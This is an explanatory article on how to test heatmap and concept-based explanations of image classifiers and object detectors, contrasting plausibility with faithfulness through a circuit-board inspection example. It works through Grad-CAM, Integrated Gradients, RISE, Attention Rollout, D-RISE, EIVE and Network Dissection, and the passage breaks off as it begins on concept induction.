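# Testing explanations of image classifiers and object detectors against expert judgement

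## What does it mean for an explanation of an image label to be correct?

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a whole image one or more labels, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray or "defective" for a photograph of a circuit board. An object detector finds objects within an image and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. In the same photograph, it might draw a small box around one solder joint, with the label "crack" and a score of 0.91. Both kinds of network learn from images that people have labelled. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match those labels. Nobody writes down the rules that result, and an engineer can read every number and still not know why the network labelled a particular board defective.

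Interpretability methods, also called explainable AI (XAI), try to fill that gap. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of some or all of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms people can understand. For images, there are two main families of explanations.

A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is an overlay that scores each region of the image by its supposed influence on the output. For an object detector, a heatmap can explain one detection at a time, so a photograph with five boxes may need five heatmaps. *CE-FAM* (2025) and *PIEDet* (2026), which both propose alternatives, point out that a heatmap shows where the important features are but leaves the viewer to work out what they are. A bright patch over a solder joint could mean that the crack,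 the shine of the metal, or the shape of the pad underneath mattered.

The other family assigns concepts to parts of the network. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in images, such as "wheel" or "cracked solder joint". The part may be a unit (one neuron or channel) or a subnetwork (a set of units or connections that supposedly does one job). One such explanation is that unit 212 responds to cracked solder joints and that its activity pushed the output towards "defective".

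Anyone can tell whether a heatmap for the label "dog" has landed on the dog. Explanations are harder to check for the labels people use in their work, such as diseases and product defects. It takes a radiologist to point to the shadow that justifies "pneumonia", and an inspector to point to the joint that justifies rejecting a board. These domain experts are trained in the work the labels come from and need not know any machine learning. Asking them whether an explanation is correct seems the obvious test. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), companies often have domain experts audit a model to make sure that its behaviour fits expert intuition. How much such an audit establishes depends on what "correct" means.

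### Right label, plausible explanation, faithful explanation

Calling an explanation "correct" can mean that the label is right, that an expert would give the same reason for the label, or that the network's output depended on what the explanation describes.

An inspector can determine whether the label is correct by examining the board under a microscope. The other two questions are whether the explanation is *plausible* and whether it is *faithful*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines these terms for networks that process text, but the definitions apply equally well to images. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model".

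Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) similarly distinguish decision accuracy from explanation accuracy in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A decision is accurate if the system got the answer right, and an explanation is accurate if it correctly describes how the system got there. A system can have either kind of accuracy without the other.

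An image label is correct if it matches what is in the image, but an explanation of that label is correct only if it accurately describes the classifier. People often judge the two together when they deal with each other. If a colleague fails a board and says "that joint is cracked", a glance at the joint seems to check both the verdict and the reason. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, argue that this habit is misleading when applied to a network. They compare explanation methods to a microscope or an MRI scanner, which show what is otherwise hidden. An MRI scanner would be faulty if it showed healthy organs because doctors expected them.

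*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a loan application. "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "why am I not credit-worthy?" are different questions, but even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble telling them apart. For the circuit board, the two questions are "why did the network call this board defective?" and "why is this board defective?" The inspector has the expertise to answer the second question but has no special access to the network that would help answer the first.

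### The circuit board, case by case

Suppose a factory trains a classifier on photographs of circuit boards, and most of the defective boards in the training set came from one bad production lot. Both a cracked solder joint and the lot number printed in a corner of the board are then correlated with the label "defective". Training only adjusts the network to match the labels, so it could learn to use either cue. Given a new photograph of a board with a cracked joint, the classifier labels it defective, and a heatmap method marks one region. An inspector looks at the heatmap and accepts or rejects that region as the reason for the label.

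| Heatmap marks | Network used | Inspector | Heatmap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| solder joint | solder joint | accepts | faithful |
| solder joint | lot number | accepts | unfaithful |
| lot number | solder joint | rejects | unfaithful |
| lot number | lot number | rejects | faithful |

The inspector sees only the board and the heatmap, so the verdict can depend only on the left-hand column.

If the heatmap marks the joint while the network used the lot number, the inspector accepts a false explanation of the network's decision. This is the dangerous case because the factory now believes that its classifier recognises cracks, and the next lot of boards, with cracked joints and an unfamiliar number, may pass inspection. Such heatmaps need not arise by chance. Jin and colleagues warn that if engineers tune an explanation method to resemble human explanations without also requiring it to be faithful,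 the results can look right while having nothing to do with the decision.

If the network did use the lot number and the heatmap marks it, the inspector will reject a correct explanation, because no inspector would fail a board for its lot number. Yet this heatmap is arguably the most useful of the four, since it exposes a serious fault in the network. Nauta and colleagues explain that an odd-looking explanation may come from an error in the model or in the explanation method, and that you can't tell which by looking at it. If the factory responds by trying other heatmap methods until it finds one its inspectors prefer, it will discard the evidence of the network's fault.

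Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, use a similar grid in which the model and the explanation method can each be sound or flawed. They mark only the cell in which both are sound as safe for a person who judges an explanation by whether it looks right. Even an inspector who correctly rejects a heatmap for marking the lot number, when the network really used the joint, may go on to blame the network, which was working properly.

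The same four combinations can also occur when the label is wrong. Suppose a board is sound but has a joint that looks dull, as lead-free solder often does, and the classifier labels the board defective. A heatmap on the dull joint may seem reasonable to an inspector, who would look for trouble there too. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong decision a *misleading explanation*, because it gives people grounds to accept the mistake. The heatmap can be both misleading in this sense and faithful, if the network did use the joint and treated dullness as a sign of damage. Counting both right and wrong labels, there are eight combinations, all logically possible.

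Concept-based explanations have the same problem. An inspector who reads that the unit for "cracked solder joint" produced the label can confirm that cracks are a good reason to fail a board. Confirming that the unit responds to cracks, and that the label depended on it, requires evidence about the network. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) grades the plausibility of such explanations by how many of their concepts are relevant to the output. By that measure, an explanation that named both "cracked solder joint" and "lot number" would be partly plausible, but it could still be entirely faithful if the network relied on both.

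### Why experts cannot see faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve any human judgement of the explanation, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against answers that people supply, because a method should be able to explain wrong outputs as well as right ones, but these answers record what the model should have done.

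Jin and colleagues reach a similar result by examining what goes into each score. A plausibility score compares the explanation with what a person would mark, while a faithfulness score compares it with the network. Replacing the network while keeping the heatmap fixed would therefore leave the plausibility score unchanged. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise states that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so an explanation's agreement with that knowledge gives no useful information about the model's inner mechanism.

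Expert opinion still has some value. Jin and colleagues discuss a common defence of plausibility, that plausible explanations indicate a network has learned the features people use. This inference holds only if the heatmap is faithful, which the inspector cannot establish. If engineers have established it separately, the inspector's acceptance is a well-informed judgement of the network rather than only of a picture. An inspector's rejection can be useful too. Jin and colleagues note that implausible explanations of right decisions can help people detect bias or discover something new. In the factory, the network might have picked up a sign of bad solder that no inspector has noticed.

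*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still distinguishes plausible from faithful explanations, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. With the circuit board, an engineer could paint over the solder joint and see whether the score for "defective" falls (a deletion test), or switch off units inside the network and see how the output changes (ablation).

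An explanation will rarely be entirely correct or entirely incorrect. A real network might depend mostly on the joint and a little on the lot number, or on the lot number only when the photograph is blurred. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so it is always possible to find some input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether that is faithful enough for the purpose.

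### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. In *application-grounded* evaluation, domain experts do their real job, or part of it, with the explanations available. For example, inspectors sort boards, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. It is cheaper and draws on a larger pool of people. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and computes a formal proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model, though it also suits immature methods and cases where such experiments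 would be unethical.

This classification is independent of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. A computer can measure how much a heatmap overlaps with marks that inspectors made earlier, and the result is still a measure of plausibility even though no inspector takes part in the test. A deletion test doesn't need people either, but it is meant to measure faithfulness.

An explanation can improve users' performance on the real task, the most demanding of the three, without being faithful to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains decisions about text by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right and perform better, even though the highlights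 have nothing to do with how the model decided.

### What the developer, the inspector and the auditor need

Whether that is acceptable depends on who is using the explanation. The developer of the circuit-board classifier wants to find its faults before customers do. A faithful heatmap that highlights the lot number is useful to the developer, even if it looks absurd, but a plausible heatmap that hides the classifier's reliance on the lot number is worse than no heatmap.

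The inspector has to scrap a board or let it through. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes users as needing explanations that help them decide whether and how to act on an output, or justify what they did. Domain experts also want explanations in the language of their own field and may not need to understand the technical workings, according to *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022). A mark on the right joint, shown within a second or two, may be all the inspector can use, but it still has to help the inspector notice when the classifier is wrong.

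A safety auditor has to vouch for a system across thousands of boards, most of which nobody has made yet. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, names four groups who need explanations: developers, certifiers, people who work with the system, such as flight crews, and people who analyse afterwards what it did, such as accident investigators. Flight crews want explanations suited to the operation under way. Developers and investigators want a very detailed view of the system's inner function. EASA's listed purposes for explanations outside operations include tracing causal relationships between input and output, exposing bias and supporting certification. (EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until August 12, 2026.) *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites a standard from the engineering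 association IEEE that adds lawyers and expert witnesses to the list of groups.

An explanation that is only convincing is dangerous for people in these roles. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences. The auditor of the circuit-board classifier is in a similar position. Heatmaps that inspectors have approved would show that the marks fall on solder joints, but the auditor would still have to find out what happens when the lot number changes.

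## How are heatmaps made for classifiers and object detectors?

There are two ways to make a heatmap. One uses numbers from inside the network, and the other changes the image and measures how the output responds. The choice often depends on whether the user has access to those internal numbers. A factory that trained its own circuit-board classifier has them all, but a factory that buys one may only be able to send photographs to the vendor and get labels and scores back. The methods also differ in how long they take and how small a detail they can show, which matters for defects such as hairline cracks.

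For classifiers, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and Attention Rollout use the network's internals to make a heatmap, while RISE needs only its outputs. Object detectors need their own methods, such as D-RISE, which adapts RISE to detectors, and EIVE, which makes a heatmap from the internal signals of one family of detectors.

### Grad-CAM: weighting the last feature maps

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image in successive layers. Each channel of a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers (activations) that are high wherever the channel's pattern appears. Early layers have fine grids and respond to simple patterns such as edges, while later layers have coarser grids and respond to more meaningful patterns such as parts of objects. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer because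 they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

To find out which channels mattered for a label, the method uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the label's score would change if one number in the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM runs the image through the network once, takes the score y for the chosen label, and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map. For each feature map Aₖ, it averages the gradients over all Z cells to get a single weight:

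wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap's value at each cell is then the weighted sum of the activations there, with negative totals set to zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose the circuit-board classifier had only two channels in its last layer. One responds to dark lines and has a weight of 0.5 for "defective", and the other responds to smooth, shiny solder and has a weight of −0.3. Over a cracked joint, the activations are 4 and 1, so the heatmap's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Over a sound joint, they are 0 and 5, which gives −1.5. The method replaces this with zero, so an inspector can't see what counted against "defective". Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those areas probably belong to other labels.

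Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top. The whole procedure takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and part of a backward pass (the computation of gradients), but it needs access to the network's activations and gradients.

The grid is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested. In their example, a photograph labelled "tiger cat", the heatmap clearly shows where the cat is but not why the network predicted that kind of cat. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a separate pixel-level map, which makes the cat's stripes stand out.

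Grad-CAM is a class activation mapping method, and these methods are among the most common types of explanation in visual inspection, according to *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026). Researchers have also developed sharper variants for surface defects, including LTGrad-CAM, which adds information from the finer grids of earlier layers.

### Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients from a black image

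Computing gradients all the way back to the pixels would give a much finer map, but a gradient describes only the effect of a slight change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its single input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit, even though the input is responsible for the entire score. A classifier that is already certain about a crack may behave the same way, because making the crack slightly fainter doesn't change the score.

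Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and moving in a straight line to the real one. The images along the way look like the photograph fading in from black. If x is the photograph, x′ the baseline and F the network's score, the attribution to pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the photograph). In the example with one input, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5, and the attribution is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1. The input now gets credit for the whole score.

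This illustrates a general property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, that the attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Completeness can also be used to check the calculation. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which is usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. The method works with any type of network, as long as gradients with respect to the pixels are available.

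Completeness does not determine how to divide the credit. Suppose a network's output is the smaller of two inputs, which have the values 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be changed from the baseline to their actual values, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Two methods can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same network and image even when both are computed correctly.

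The baseline also affects the result. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that the network scores near zero and that contains no sign of any object. A black image usually qualifies, but then xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel in the input, so that pixel gets no attribution, however much the network relied on it. A completely black crack could appear in the heatmap only through the lighter pixels around it.

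A fine-grained map may also differ from the shape an expert would draw. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. An eye specialist asked to mark the same lesion might well mark the whole lesion, including its interior.

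### RISE: hiding parts of the image at random

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use nothing but the network's outputs. Their method covers random parts of the image, records the score, and repeats this thousands of times. A region is important if the score tends to be high when that region is visible. More precisely, the importance of a pixel is the expected score over all the masks that leave it visible. With N random masks, the estimate for pixel λ is

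S(λ) ≈ (1/(p × N)) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it, I ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, f is the score, and p is the chance that a mask leaves any given pixel visible.

A 2 × 2 image is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the photograph of a circuit board consists of four squares, with a cracked joint at the top left. The classifier gives "defective" a score of 0.9 when it can see that square and 0.1 when it can't, and it ignores the other three. Each of these four masks leaves two squares visible:

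| Mask | Visible squares | Score for "defective" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left, top right | 0.9 |
| 2 | bottom left, bottom right | 0.1 |
| 3 | top left, bottom left | 0.9 |
| 4 | top right, bottom right | 0.1 |

With p = 0.5 and N = 4, the sum for each square has to be divided by 2:

- top left: (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.9
- top right: (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5
- bottom left: (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5
- bottom right: (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1

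The cracked joint correctly gets the highest value. But the heatmap ranks two of the other squares above the third, even though the classifier ignores all three. This is because the top-right and bottom-left squares were each visible in a mask that also showed the crack, while the bottom-right square never was. With all 16 possible masks, all three would get 0.5, since the crack is visible in half of the masks that show each of them. A value of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a square contributed anything. Only the differences between squares are informative, and with few masks, some of those differences are due to chance.

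Real images need many more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another, each requiring a forward pass, and they acknowledge that the method is computationally heavy and sometimes produces noisy maps. They draw each mask on a 7 × 7 grid, enlarge it with soft edges and shift it by a random amount. They don't mask pixels individually because a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 of them, so the number of possible masks would be astronomical, and because changes to scattered pixels can affect a network's score disproportionately. Each grid cell covers 32 pixels across, so smaller details blur into their surroundings.

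*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, describes RISE as applicable to any vision model because it needs no access to the model's internal structure. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, note that methods of this kind work even on vendors' closed models. They also warn that masking can distort the heatmap, because blacking out part of a tissue slide creates something that is not tissue, and the network reacts to it. The same could happen with a circuit board if a black square looked like a burnt component.

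### Attention Rollout: tracing information through a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. An extra classification token also gathers information from the patches, and the network computes the label from this token at the end. The attention weights of the last layer can be used as a heatmap, but by then every token already contains a mixture of information from many patches. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found that attention was almost uniform in the higher layers of their text model.

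Their method, Attention Rollout, traces the information back to the input. It first averages the weights over each layer's heads, which are sets of attention weights that work in parallel. This gives one matrix W per layer. A transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, so part of every token passes through unchanged. To account for this, the method mixes W equally with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the results for all L layers:

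A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Multiplying the matrices adds up the contributions of all the paths by which information could have travelled. Suppose that, in a network with two layers, the classification token takes 0.2 of its content from patch X in the second layer, and patch X took 0.3 of its content from patch Y in the first. That path contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to patch Y's total. The classification token's row in the final matrix contains one total per patch, and these totals form the heatmap. The method needs a single forward pass and the attention weights, but no gradients.

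The map has one cell per patch. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) gives the number of patches as N = HW/P² for an image of H × W pixels and patches P pixels wide. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches therefore produces a 14 × 14 map with 196 cells, the same size as a Grad-CAM map from VGG.

A more serious limitation of rollout is that it produces the same heatmap whichever label one wants to explain, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. An inspector who requested heatmaps for "defective" and "sound" would get the same picture twice. Rollout also ignores every part of the network except the attention weights, and it can't distinguish information that raised the score from information that lowered it. Abnar and Zuidema themselves caution that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions.

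More recent methods keep this idea but fix parts of it. Ayyar and colleagues argue that averaging over heads blurs important patterns, so they trace each head separately and keep only the values well above that head's mean. A second version multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for a chosen label. This allows "defective" and "sound" to have different heatmaps, but it requires a backward pass.

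### D-RISE: explaining one box at a time

All these methods explain a single number or, for rollout, the state of a single token. An object detector produces multiple outputs. It typically proposes many overlapping boxes, then discards the weak ones and the duplicates. Each remaining box has a label and a position, so an explanation needs to cover both why the detector found a crack, for example, and why it drew the box where it did.

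Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to this problem and called the result D-RISE. The user first chooses one box as the target, which the method represents as a vector:

d = [L, O, P]

L contains the coordinates of the box's corners. O is the objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. P lists the probability of each possible label. For a target box labelled "crack", O is 1, and P has a 1 for "crack" and a 0 for every other label.

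The method then masks the photograph at random, as RISE does, and runs the detector on each masked version. With a classifier, the next step would be to read off the score for "defective". With a detector, there is no fixed output to read, because the boxes move, grow, shrink or vanish when parts of the image are hidden. D-RISE therefore compares the target t with every box j that the detector proposes for the masked image:

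s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

The first factor is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The second is the cosine similarity of the label probabilities, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if the boxes have no label in common. The third is the proposal's objectness score, which the method leaves out for detectors that don't produce one. Because the factors are multiplied, the result is low if any of them is low.

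The best match determines the weight of mask i, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks:

wᵢ = maxⱼ s(t, j)

H = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ

Suppose one mask leaves the cracked joint visible, and the detector proposes two boxes. The first has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, a label similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, so its total is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68. The second box is around another crack elsewhere on the board. Its label similarity is 1 and its objectness is 0.95, but its total is 0 because it doesn't overlap the target. The mask's weight is the higher total, 0.68. If another mask hides the joint and its best match scores 0.05, that mask adds almost nothing to the heatmap.

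D-RISE takes into account the location of the box as well as its label. If a mask hides the rim of the joint but not the crack, the detector may still be sure that there is a crack but draw the box twice as large, which halves the IoU and therefore the mask's weight. The rim then shows up as important. RISE would miss this if it used only the score for "crack". *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024), which compares such methods for industrial use, likewise states that RISE can be adapted to detectors but mainly explains the label, while D-RISE explains both label and location. However, D-RISE combines the two in one number, so its heatmap alone can't show whether the rim mattered for the label or for the location of the box.

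Petsiuk and colleagues (2020) found that the box a detector draws can differ from the parts of the image it used. Detectors used ski poles to find skis, and a tap outside the box helped one to locate a sink. A heatmap can also be made for a box that a person draws. For example, an inspector could draw a box around a crack that the detector missed and find out which parts of the photograph, when visible, bring the detector's proposals closest to that box.

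D-RISE needs only a detector's outputs, but these must include the proposed boxes and their label probabilities. A vendor's system that returns only its final boxes, each with one label and one score, would provide much less of this information. The method is also slow. With 5,000 masks on a 16 × 16 grid, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a V100 graphics processor. These times cover all the boxes in an image, since D-RISE reuses the same masked runs for each box.

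### EIVE: using the detector's own attention

Detection transformers, which are based on a model called DETR, make it easier to explain one box at a time. They have a fixed set of object queries, each of which can become one detected object. In every layer of the decoder, the final part of the network, each query gathers information from locations in the image through cross-attention. The attention weights of the query that became the "crack" box therefore already form a map of where it gathered information.

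*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) turns these weights into a heatmap. It first scores each query by multiplying the query's probability for the target's label by the IoU of its box with the target box, and picks the query with the highest score. D-RISE makes a similar comparison, but EIVE makes it only once, on the original image. EIVE then collects the chosen query's attention maps from all six decoder layers and gives more weight to layers in which the query already matched the target well.

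To merge the layers, it computes the arithmetic and geometric means at each location and takes the square root of their product. With two equally weighted layers, a location with values of 0.4 and 0.4 gets a merged value of 0.4. A location with values of 0.8 and 0 has the same arithmetic mean, but its merged value is 0 because its geometric mean is 0. This gives more weight to locations that the query attended to in every layer and makes the heatmap more compact.

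EIVE needs only a detection transformer's attention weights, not gradients or masks. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, it added 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object to the detector's normal running time, compared with about 0.16 to 0.22 seconds for Grad-CAM and 18 to 56 seconds for D-RISE with 2,000 masks. The comparison somewhat disadvantages D-RISE, which can share its runs among all the objects in an image. On crowded street scenes, D-RISE's time fell to 7 to 16 seconds per object, still far more than EIVE's 0.34 to 0.37 seconds.

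EIVE is faster than D-RISE because it uses attention weights to show where a query gathered information, instead of testing what happens to a detection when part of the image is missing. The weights don't show whether that information counted for or against "crack". Earlier layers have also mixed information from across the image, so attention to one location may pick up evidence that came from another.

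Xiang and colleagues also propose an optional training method that rewards the detector's queries for attending to the area in and around the correct box. For one detector trained on COCO, this raised the share of the heatmap inside the box from 79% to 94% and slightly improved detection. The method changes the detector as well as the heatmap. But after this training, a heatmap that falls on the object is weaker evidence that the detector would have relied on the object without it.

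### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Runs of the model | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | activations and gradients | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | cell of the last feature map (14 × 14 in VGG) |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 20–300 forward and backward | single pixel |
| RISE | outputs | 4,000–8,000 forward | roughly a cell of the mask grid (7 × 7) |
| Attention Rollout | attention weights | 1 forward | patch (often 14 × 14) |
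| D-RISE | outputs, including proposed boxes | 2,000–5,000 forward | roughly a cell of the mask grid (16 × 16) |
| EIVE | outputs and attention weights | 1 forward | cell of the detector's feature maps |

A factory with a closed model must choose between RISE and D-RISE. D-RISE takes 70 seconds per heatmap, so 1,000 photographs would take more than 19 hours on one processor. That may be acceptable for an audit, but it is too slow for an inspector who has a second or two per board.

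### Why a coarse map cannot outline a small crack

Suppose a crack is 3 pixels wide and 15 pixels long in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. With a 14 × 14 grid, each cell of the heatmap covers 16 × 16 = 256 pixels, and the crack may fit entirely inside one of them. The heatmap has only one number for that cell, so it can't show whether the important part was the crack, the solder beside it or a speck of dust in the corner. Enlarging the grid turns the square into a smooth blob, which looks more precise but contains no new information. Even if the heatmap highlighted only that cell, its IoU with an inspector's 45-pixel outline of the crack would be 45/256, or about 0.18.

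In an even more extreme case, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, explained classifiers of wafer maps, 64 × 64 images that show which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. The pattern of faults, such as a scratch or a ring around the edge, determines the label. One classifier was Swin, a transformer whose layers produce increasingly coarse grids, and its final feature map has only 2 × 2 cells. A ring around the edge passes through all four, so a Grad-CAM heatmap at that resolution can't distinguish it from a wafer that is faulty all over. For the same images, their vision transformer, with 4-pixel patches, gave Attention Rollout a 16 × 16 grid. The detail an explanation can show therefore depends partly on the network being explained.

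A finer grid also needs more masks for a good estimate, so the heatmaps became speckled when Petsiuk and colleagues (2020) used masks of 30 × 30 cells instead of 16 × 16 for D-RISE. Integrated Gradients scores single pixels, but only those of the image the network received. If a factory shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 224, a solder joint 40 pixels wide ends up about 2 pixels wide, and no heatmap can show a crack within it. Engineers would have to cut the photograph into pieces and give those to the network at full resolution, which may mean retraining it.

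## How are parts of a network matched to concepts?

Concept-based methods compare a network's activations with concepts to try to name what the network responds to, whereas a heatmap only shows where it is in the image. They do this for single units, directions that combine many units, features that a second network extracts, and whole subnetworks.

In each method, a program finds a pattern in the activations, and the name for that pattern comes from another source, such as a labelled data set, a folder of example pictures, a language model, or a person who looks at images. Each method also makes assumptions about how the network stores concepts. All of them need the activations, and some also need gradients, so a factory that buys a closed classifier can't use these methods.

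### Network Dissection: comparing a unit with labelled outlines

The simplest approach is to take one unit at a time and see what is in the image where the unit is active. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this with a data set called Broden, which merges several collections of everyday images. People have outlined the objects, parts and materials in these images, and every pixel also has a colour name. Labels for textures and scenes apply to whole images. The method scores each unit as if its job were to outline a concept:

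1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature map for each one.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the outlines and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the outlines of every concept.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), with both areas added up over the images before the division:

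IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

Here Mₖ is the area that unit k marks in an image, and L_c is the outlined area of concept c. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

Suppose a factory tries this on two 100 × 100 pixel photographs in which an inspector has outlined the cracks and solder joints. The threshold lets through 0.5% of the 20,000 pixels, or 100 in total.

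| Photograph | Unit marks | Crack outline | Shared with crack | Joint outline | Shared with joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 400 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 400 | 30 |

For "crack", the shared area is 30 + 10 = 40 pixels and the combined area is 80 + 60 = 140, so the score is 40/140 ≈ 0.29. For "solder joint", it is 90/810 ≈ 0.11. Both scores are above 0.04, so the unit counts as a detector for both concepts. Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring name, here "crack", even though 60 of the unit's 100 marked pixels lie outside the cracks.

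Real scores are often no higher than this. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show two units of a large classifier that score 0.29 and 0.26 for "train", and two that score 0.14 and 0.09 for "house". At the cut-off of 0.04, a marked area and an outline of equal size share less than 8% of their pixels. Scores are low partly because of the threshold in step 2, since a unit that marks 0.5% of all pixels can't cover a concept that fills 5% of them. Bau and colleagues wanted to compare networks, and they found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. The cut-off matters more for finding out what one particular unit does.

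The program matches units to concepts, but it can choose only from the concepts that people labelled in Broden. A unit that responds to something Broden lacks will get a low score, however clear its pattern. A factory would need its own outlines of cracks, pads and lot numbers, and only its inspectors could draw some of them.

Network Dissection also relies on the assumption that single units are a sensible place to look for concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises places. They used a random rotation to replace the 256 units of one layer with 256 mixtures of those units, without losing any information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. This supports the assumption, although a unit that matches one concept may still respond to others.

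### Concept induction: naming a unit from lists of objects

Outlining every crack and pad is slow. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs only a list of the objects in each image. They trained a classifier to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, and studied the 64 units of a layer near its output.

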